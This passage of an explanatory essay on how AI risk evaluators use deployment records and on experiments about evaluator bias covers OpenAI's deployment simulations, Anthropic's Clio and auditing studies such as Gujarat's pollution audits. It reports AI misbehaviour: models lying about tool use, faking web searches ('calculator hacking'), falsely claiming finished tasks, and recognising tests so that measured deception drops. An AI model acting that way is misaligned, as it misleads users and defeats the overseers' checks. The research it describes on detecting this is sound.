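But the study measures code quality rather than danger, and a clumsy fix is usually just a nuisance. METR also used the maintainers' verdicts as the standard of correctness without checking them against later events, such as whether the rejected fixes would have caused more bugs. Nobody unfamiliar with the projects reviewed the same fixes, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from knowing the project and how much from simply having a competent person read the code. The maintainers rejected a third of the human fixes, which suggests that informed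 judges can be inconsistent too.

The models had only one attempt at each problem, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the complaints and does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark as flawed, so part of the gap may be specific to this benchmark.

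### Who predicted the laboratory result

Forecasts of the laboratory trial give some evidence on whether experts can predict such gaps. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, before the results were known, what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

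| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were the least accurate. The groups were so small that the differences could be due to chance, although the same ranking appeared in more than three quarters of the samples that the researchers redrew from their data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts in an earlier tournament with 169 participants were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions.

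Neither result is strong evidence against the value of deployment knowledge, because knowing virology is different from knowing how beginners use a chatbot. A virologist may never have watched a novice ask a chatbot for help with a failed experiment. The results do suggest that evaluators shouldn't assume subject expertise makes them good at predicting what other people can do with a model.

None of the trials described here used a model released in 2026. After the forecasters learned the laboratory results, their median prediction was that 7 per cent of novices with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that scores on AI benchmarks have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so these predictions could be too low.

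### A trial of what evaluators know

These studies show that tests without users can mislead, but none of them randomly varied how much evaluators knew about deployment, so they don't show that this knowledge helps evaluators predict harm. A trial could test this by giving all evaluators the same model and test results, giving usage data to a randomly chosen group of them, and scoring everyone's forecasts against later incidents.

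Suppose researchers recruit 200 evaluators from companies, nonprofits and government institutes shortly before a model's release. All receive the test results and a description of the product. A random half also receive the developer's usage data for the previous model, including incident records. The other half receive a document of the same length about AI incidents in general, so any difference between the groups comes from the usage data rather than from extra reading.

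Each evaluator then estimates the probability of each event that the researchers have precisely defined. One event might be that, within six months, customers report more than 100 confirmed cases of the model deleting files without permission. After six months, a panel that hasn't seen the forecasts decides which events occurred.

The researchers could grade each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the deletions happen, a forecast of 60 per cent scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and one of 20 per cent scores 0.64. If they don't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.04. An evaluator therefore can't improve their score simply by sounding more worried. If usage data help, the group that received them should have the lower average score.

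The researchers would need many events spread over several models and developers. With a single release, all 200 evaluators would be predicting the same events, so one surprise could decide the result however many evaluators took part. The trial should include some models with new abilities, since theory predicts that records of past use will mislead evaluators about them.

A developer that reads a forecast may fix the problem, so the incident never happens and the evaluator who foresaw it gets a bad score. Sealing the forecasts would prevent this, but nobody should withhold a warning about a serious danger. Researchers could instead use models already on the market, give evaluators only the records that existed on the release date, and score their forecasts against incidents that never became public. Developers would have to share their private incident logs, and the researchers would need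 a way to check that the logs were complete.

Even a large trial would reveal little about catastrophes, because they are too rare to score. It would also measure only how well evaluators foresee problems, not whether they would report them candidly when a release was at stake, since no release would depend on their answers in the trial and they would have no reason to hold anything back.

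## What records of deployed systems add to risk evaluation

OpenAI has run a similar trial, with an automated procedure instead of the 200 evaluators. Its staff used records of an older model to forecast how often a new one would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. Other researchers have used records to look for misuse that nobody had thought to test for, or to check a vendor's claims at sites where people use its product.

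### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's researchers wrote about "production evaluations" in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method's successor. The researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model and delete everything that came after each message. The new model then writes the next reply, in a copy of the product that is as realistic as they can make it. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another model grades every reply against a fixed list of known kinds, and the share it flags is the forecast of how often they will occur after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers grade real conversations with it in the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

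Because the test uses real users' messages, it has the same mix of uses as the old model's traffic, and evaluators don't have to estimate how common each use is. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to false claims of having finished a task. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The main forecasts therefore cover ordinary chat rather than long agent tasks like those that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

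### How good the forecasts were

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table gives five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, including some of the best and worst. All figures are replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | Old model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
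|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model does a sum with its web browser tool while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast of its rate was too low by a factor of 21, but the method was better at discovering the behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found it by running their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so OpenAI could have caught it before release.

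The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler methods, one of which uses "challenging prompts", real messages that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

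The other method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that the simulation would do better than this, but its average score was slightly worse, although it was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It was also closer in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, though, because assuming no change is bound to do badly where there was a change, and nobody knows before release which rates will change.

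OpenAI's employees were testing their own method, so they had a reason to want it to succeed. Their paper reports the failed prediction plainly, while OpenAI's shorter summary gives only the comparison for rates that changed. The team revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out but before any team member had seen the results, and corrected some errors afterwards.

To find the source of the mistakes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages no longer came from conversations with the old model, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. People asked the new model for fairly similar things to what they had asked the old one,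 and the researchers' main difficulty was reproducing the product around the model.

Outsiders can try the same method with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private records. The models and the method were the same and only the conversations differed, so this comparison comes close to measuring the value of deployment knowledge. The WildChat forecasts were still useful, as they correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

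### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. Suppose a model deceives users in 1 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, an evaluator will measure a deception rate of 0.01 per cent, and running more of the same tests won't correct the error.

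Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each standard test as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many of the tests recognisable.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested without being asked, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone would judge or monitor it. They found such thoughts in 62 per cent of tests for scheming and 76 per cent of tests for cheating, but in only about 0.1 per cent of real and replayed conversations. This check works only if the model's written reasoning accurately reflects its thinking, which may not remain true of future models.

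Agent tasks are harder to replay. An agent may read files, run code and send requests to other computers, and the results depend on the state of those systems at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 records of employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. At first, a third model that compared simulated and real sessions picked the simulated one as real 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, once the second model had the original code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

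OpenAI used this method to study GPT-5.5 before its employees began using the model, and found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. An evaluator without records of the company's internal use could not have run that test.

### Finding misuse across many conversations

OpenAI's forecasts mostly concern misbehaviour that somebody has already described. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that Anthropic built to find unexpected uses of its Claude models. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings and discards groups from too few people. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information. Staff browse the descriptions without reading the conversations.

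In a test, Clio correctly categorised 94 per cent of almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio's privacy protection has no formal guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from Clio's output.

Clio revealed misuse that is invisible in any single conversation. One large group consisted of requests from many accounts for search keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. A test that grades one reply at a time would have missed the operation because each reply was acceptable. Staff also used Clio to find a network of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for explicit role-play, and people who were reselling access to Claude.

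Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers, the automatic filters that flag harmful conversations. The filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31 per cent of one group of role-play conversations on sensitive themes. They also flagged innocent requests for help with job applications and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Usage records can therefore reveal false alarms as well as missed problems, although here another Claude model judged whether the filters were right.

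When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. It can then trace results to individual accounts, and a few authorised employees may read flagged conversations. The promise that nobody reads users' conversations applies to research on general usage.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. It measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives a rate of one in 1,300 for distorted beliefs. At that rate, 1,000 test conversations would contain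 fewer than one case on average, while 1.5 million would contain about 1,150.

These studies show that usage records can reveal problems that ordinary tests miss. But the misuse Anthropic described in detail was mostly spam, explicit content and resold access, so the studies provide little evidence about whether records would help evaluators find cyberattacks or biological threats.

### Learning from other products' failures

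An evaluator without a developer's records can still study failures that became public. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that takes a description of a new AI product and suggests past incidents that might be relevant to it. The tool draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection. A language model classifies the product and every incident by eight features, such as the technology, the field of use and the intended users. The tool then ranks the incidents by how similar their descriptions are to the product's and how many features they share with it, with some features counting more than others.

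For Selzy, an email marketing product, RiskLens suggested a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler search, which compared only the wording of the descriptions, suggested a case in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge to a user.

GPT-4o preferred RiskLens's suggestion to the simpler search's in 86 per cent of 246 comparisons. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings that the researchers used to train the tool, which weakens this evidence. One of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of a sample of 50 comparisons. Tang and colleagues also had 21 people, mostly students and researchers, draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks and revise it after using RiskLens. The participants rated their revised plans higher, but there was no control group, and a second attempt might have been better even without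 the tool.

The study tested whether the incidents seemed relevant, not whether the products later failed in similar ways. Incident collections also omit cases where nothing went wrong, so evaluators can use them to decide what to test but not to estimate how often a failure will occur.

### Checking a claim at the place of use

An older case from medicine shows what an evaluator can learn from local records. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sells a program that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version, released in 2018, was a statistical formula that produced a risk score rather than text.

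One measure of such a program's accuracy is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Random scores would give 50 per cent. Epic reported 76 to 83 per cent. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found 63 per cent. The program raised alerts for 18 per cent of patients and still missed two thirds of those with sepsis.

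University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the difference between the accuracy Epic claimed and the accuracy researchers found. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The program could therefore get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor already suspected. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis that meant little to hospitals or patients.

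A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital system shows how much timing matters. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the program's accuracy was 87 per cent when the researchers counted its scores from the whole hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 62 per cent when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent for scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. An evaluator has to know how doctors work to understand why the lowest figure matters most.

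The Michigan researchers knew the hospital and had no stake in Epic's sales. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic’s sepsis prediction model*, their hospital system licensed the program from Epic. Either their knowledge of the hospital or their independence could explain why they reported a lower figure than Epic did, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

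Tests in hospitals can also support a developer's figures. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis program at four American health systems and found accuracy of 82 to 92 per cent, in line with Epic's 83 to 86. Each system had first adjusted the program to its own past patients. Even so, to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

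### What the records leave out

Suppose an evaluator checks 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3 in 10,000. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the evaluator can therefore rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000, but not lower ones. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations. If the evaluator notices only half of the failures in the sample, the limit doubles to about 6 in 10,000, or 60,000 failures.

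Larger samples make rare failures easier to detect, but only slowly. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. To rule out more than ten failures among 100 million conversations, the evaluator would need to examine about 30 million and find none. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

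Knowing where failures are likely makes the search easier. Suppose the dangerous failures occur only when an agent deletes files, which happens in 1 per cent of conversations. If the evaluator checks 10,000 of those conversations and finds no failures, the limit is 3 in 10,000 of them, or 300 failures among 100 million conversations overall. With a random sample of 10,000 from all conversations, the limit would be 30,000. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future versions of their method. But if the evaluator is wrong about where the failures occur, finding none in the sample doesn't limit how many there could be in other conversations.

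Williams and colleagues also warn that their results come from a series of fairly similar models and so don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. Clio can help with new abilities only after a release. For example, Anthropic used it in October 2024 to watch for unexpected problems after releasing the first version of Claude that could operate a computer.

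Privacy rules also limit what these records can show. OpenAI's study excluded temporary chats and users who had opted out, and someone planning a crime has good reason to use temporary chats or opt out. Clio's minimum group size protects individuals but would also hide a lone attacker, which is one reason Anthropic removes the minimum for safety investigations.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that developers face competitive pressure not to publish usage data, even when publication would serve the public, because rivals could use the data to learn about the developers' customers. An outside evaluator who relies on a developer's summary can't tell whether the developer left out an embarrassing group of conversations. To check, the evaluator would need to draw the sample and run the analysis on the developer's systems. The evaluator could do this without taking any customer's conversation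 out of the company.

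## Experiments on evaluators: payment, selection and background information

An evaluator with full access to a developer's records still has to interpret them, and the interpretation may depend on who is paying or what the developer said beforehand. Researchers have studied this in other professions by giving experts the same evidence while varying who hired them or what they heard first. Some have also changed how real auditors are selected and paid.

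### Same files, different employer

Forensic psychologists in American courts assess how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In real cases their opinions tend to favour the side that hired them, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that data from these cases can't explain why. Lawyers may choose experts who already favour their side.

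Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, took that choice away from the lawyers. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived some into thinking they worked for the prosecution and others for the defence. Murrie attracted experienced practitioners by offering free training, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. The experts scored each offender on two common tools, the PCL-R and the Static-99R. The PCL-R measures psychopathic traits and leaves much to the assessor's judgement, while the Static-99R is more standardised.

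Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the gap was about three points in three of the cases on the PCL-R, which runs from 0 to 40, and smaller on the more standardised tool. A legal blog post, *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), gives the largest effect as 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert in that comparison scored the offender higher than about 80 per cent of the defence experts.

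The main objection is that no offender's freedom depended on the scores, so the experts may have taken less care than they would in court. But they also had no hope of more work from the same lawyer, and in real life that hope would strengthen the tie. The difference between the tools suggests that AI evaluators' ties would matter less when a program can grade the test than when the evaluators must judge, for example, whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

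Attempts to reproduce the effect in a related field have had mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes two earlier sets of experiments in which mock experts judged a witness's statement after reading a letter from the defence or the prosecution. Sauerland and colleagues found that the letters swayed the experts' judgements, but Arbiyah and colleagues found no such effect using the same letters and case materials.

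Otzipka and Volbert ran their own experiment with 159 people in Germany who had studied how to assess witnesses' credibility. The participants read an ambiguous summary of a child abuse case, supposedly on behalf of the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, those on the alleged victim's side rated the allegation's credibility at 27 on average, and those on the defence side at 20. The differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. When naming the most compelling facts, the defence side chose significantly more evidence against the allegation, although every group chose mostly evidence against it.

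Otzipka and Volbert had planned for 206 participants, so they could easily have missed a modest effect on the ratings. The letters also contained arguments for each side, so the groups differed in what they had read as well as in whom they worked for.

Half the participants also had to list the evidence in a grid and mark whether each item fitted each of three explanations. This did not significantly change their ratings or the evidence they chose. Sauerland and colleagues asked people to consider evidence on both sides, with no more success. A structured form may make an AI evaluator's reasoning easier to follow, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to remove bias.

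### Bias that the evaluator believes

An expert who favours a client may knowingly slant their answer, or may sincerely believe the favourable one. The choice of remedy depends on which is happening, because a confidential channel can reveal what an evaluator knows but is afraid to publish, but doesn't help when the evaluator sincerely thinks the model is safe.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, first tested for bias among professionals by giving 139 auditors at a large American accounting firm five problems to which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in question had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor, a difference of about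 0.37 standard deviations. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The auditors' clients were imaginary, so the effect might be larger or smaller in practice. The auditors also had good reason to guard against bias, because they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias".

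In their second experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The buyer and seller negotiated over a fictional company. Each agent publicly endorsed or revised their client's valuation, then gave the experimenters a private one, which they were told to make as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private figure came within $3 million of the $14 million valuation set by a panel of eight professors.

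An agent who had publicly given a biased valuation without believing it could now give an honest one and collect the money. But the private valuations still favoured the client, and Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed their own biased figures. They found the same tendency in a third experiment, which varied how close the agent was to the client.

Three dollars is a small reward, and the agents were not professional valuers. They had also just committed to a partisan estimate in public, and their private estimates may have stayed close to it out of habit or a wish to be consistent. Even so, the result suggests that an AI evaluator's stake could lower the detection rate as well as the reporting rate.

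Evaluators are also unlikely to notice such a bias in themselves. Randy Otto, a forensic psychologist, told Pacific Standard that his colleagues readily accept that bias is a problem in their profession but believe they are personally unaffected.

### Telling people about the conflict

Disclosure is supposed to tell readers about an expert's bias so that they can allow for it, as the decision-maker does in the cheap talk model. METR's statement about its ties to AI companies is one such disclosure.

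Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the effect of disclosing conflicts of interest by having people estimate the value of jars of coins with an adviser's help. People who knew about an adviser's conflict did not discount the advice enough. Advisers also exaggerated more when their conflict was disclosed, partly to offset the expected discount and partly because they felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned.

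Suppose a jar holds $10 and the adviser earns more if the listener guesses high. The adviser says $12, and a trusting listener guesses $12. If the listener knows about the conflict of interest, the adviser might say $16. The listener takes off $3, thinking that is enough, and guesses $13, which is further from the true amount. These invented figures show how disclosure can leave the listener worse off even when the listener discounts the advice.

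Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, explains why people discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest too little. They have to guess how far the conflict has distorted the advice, and even a number they know to be irrelevant affects their estimates. In an older experiment, people worked out a date from their phone number before guessing when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe, and their guesses leaned towards that date.

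The evidence on disclosure is still contested. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied both of the advisers' motives for exaggerating in further experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results conflict and that feedback, penalties or professional norms reduced the harm in some experiments. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Readers of a system card rarely get such a clear signal.

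Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another experiment with coin jars, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The clients in their experiment rely on the advice themselves, so a reputation for honesty attracts business. AI developers usually choose their own evaluators, so competition among evaluators could reward leniency instead.

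### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had a market of that kind. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the terms of real auditors' work there for two years.

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a dishonest auditor's certificate. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements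 they reported.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the usual system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

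Near the end of the second year, the colleges' staff also made surprise visits to factories under the usual system, where the auditors did not know that anyone might check their work. This gave the researchers independent readings for both groups.

Under the usual system, the auditors' figures clustered just below the legal limits. For particles in chimney gases, auditors put 73 per cent of factories between three quarters of the limit and the limit. In the re-checks, only 19 per cent were in that range and 59 per cent were over the limit, compared with 7 per cent in the audits. Inventing a reading just below the limit was safe because it kept the factory out of trouble and was less conspicuous than a very low one.

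The table covers all the pollutants, using the comparison from the end of the second year.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The difference in the last row measures false reports of compliance, and the reform cut it by about 80 per cent.

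If we assume that auditors never reported a violation that didn't exist, these figures also give a rough value for the detection rate multiplied by the reporting rate. Under the usual system, 44 per cent of readings were really over the limit and auditors reported 15 or 16 per cent as over it, so they reported about 35 per cent of violations. Under the reformed system, they reported about 86 per cent. The chance that a clean reading was false fell from 34 to 8 per cent. We can't separate detection from reporting, because some auditors probably never took a sample while others may have taken one and changed the result.

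The improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms working under the reformed terms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the reformed group. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, because they made a truthful report matter most to the worst polluters. Factories at less than 1.5 times the limit received a closure notice or lost their electricity or water in under 10 per cent of cases, while those at more than ten times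 the limit did in over 70 per cent.

A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the estimate. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

### Why payment alone may not have done it

The reform changed who chose the auditor, who paid and how much, and who checked the work. It later added a reward for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of changing only who pays the auditor.

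They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. A central pool would do little if factories could still shop for a lenient auditor. Without checks, auditors could pocket a higher fee or return it to the factory as a kickback. Re-checks would be weaker if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

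There is some evidence about individual parts of the reform. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed factories jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no similar jump at the other factories. This suggests that the reward helped, but all the auditors at reformed factories became eligible for it at the start of the same year, so another change at that time could have contributed.

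Auditors who had recently had a client re-checked in the surprise visits to ordinary factories reported more accurately at other factories under the usual system. Those factories still chose and paid their auditors, so the prospect of a check may help even when the company under audit pays. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

Extra income is a less likely explanation. The fee was about 21,000 rupees more than ordinary factories paid, but starting to take proper measurements would have cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more. Firms that worked under both systems also had the same total income for all their audits, yet they reported differently at the two kinds of factory.

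An AI company that paid its evaluators through an independent fund, but still chose them and let nobody repeat their tests, would copy only one part of the Gujarat reform. The researchers estimate that the full package cost around $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on cleaner equipment, and had benefits of $7,300 per factory, though the benefit estimate is very uncertain. They warn that the results might fade after two years, for instance if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

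### When background information changes the verdict

The experiments on hiring and payment favour keeping evaluators at a distance from the developer. But evaluators need some contact to learn how people use a model, and what they learn can bias them even if they have no stake in the outcome.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested whether background information affects how experts judge fingerprints. They found five examiners who had each declared a pair of prints a match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague showed each examiner their own pair again without saying that they had seen it before, and claimed it was the pair that had led the FBI to wrongly link an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The examiners were supposed to ignore this and judge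 only the prints.

Only one of the five still called the prints a match. Three now said the prints came from different people, and one said there was not enough information to decide. These were the same prints as before, and the story contained no information about their ridges.

Five examiners is a very small sample, and no comparison group re-examined old prints without hearing the story. Examiners sometimes contradict their own earlier judgments, so we can't attribute every reversal to the story. Still, four reversals out of five are hard to dismiss as ordinary inconsistency, especially as the examiners knew they should disregard what they had heard.

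For AI evaluators, the lesson is to separate information that bears on the risk from information that only suggests an answer. An evaluator reading a record of an agent deleting files needs to know which files the agent could reach and whether anyone could restore them, but not that the company's own staff found the behaviour harmless or that the launch is on Thursday. A developer's briefing is likely to contain both kinds.

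A one-sided briefing can also make a case seem easier. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, participants rated the difficulty of the same case from 0 to 100. Those who had read only the defence's arguments rated it 35 on average, and those who had read the court's balanced letter rated it 48.

Forensic scientists have proposed that experts record a first judgement before they see potentially biasing context, a method known as sequential unmasking. An AI evaluator could read the agent's record with a plain description of its tools and permissions, then write down a verdict and lock it. The developer would then supply its interpretation and any further context, and the evaluator could revise the verdict, giving a reason. Readers could judge whether that reason is good enough, for example if the evaluator changed "serious" to "minor" after learning that the system restores deleted files every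 night. The same change would look suspicious if the only new information were the launch date.

This works for interpreting results but less well for choosing tests, which may require usage data from the start. The developer could supply the data without its own interpretation.

Making a judgement first also can't protect against something the evaluator already knows, such as who is paying. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, professional auditors knew from the start whom they were supposed to be working for. Half made their own valuation before deciding whether to accept the company's figure, and half made it afterwards. The order made no significant difference to the approval rate or to the effect of the employer.

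### Applying the results to AI evaluators

Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators by randomly varying who pays them, who selects them or what they know. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, say that evaluators' political and ideological conflicts need more research. They also say that the leading AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what becomes public. This arrangement resembles Gujarat's before the reform, which is the strongest reason to expect similar problems.

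But some of the reform's benefits depended on conditions that AI evaluation lacks. A second team can repeat a pollution measurement and get a reasonably clear answer. It can also repeat a test of whether a model can break into a practice network, if it has the same model version and tools, but it can't check in the same way whether a safeguard will hold against attackers for the next six months. Paying for accuracy would therefore be easier for capability tests than for overall judgements of risk, where the experiments on forensic experts suggest that bias can have the most influence.

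Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms could all take the same measurements. AI evaluators specialise, so a group that tests for biological risk can't easily replace one that tests for deception. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where auditors need time to learn a client's business. A long assignment would let an AI evaluator build up deployment knowledge, but it would also allow more time to form the personal ties that Moore and colleagues expected to bias judgement.

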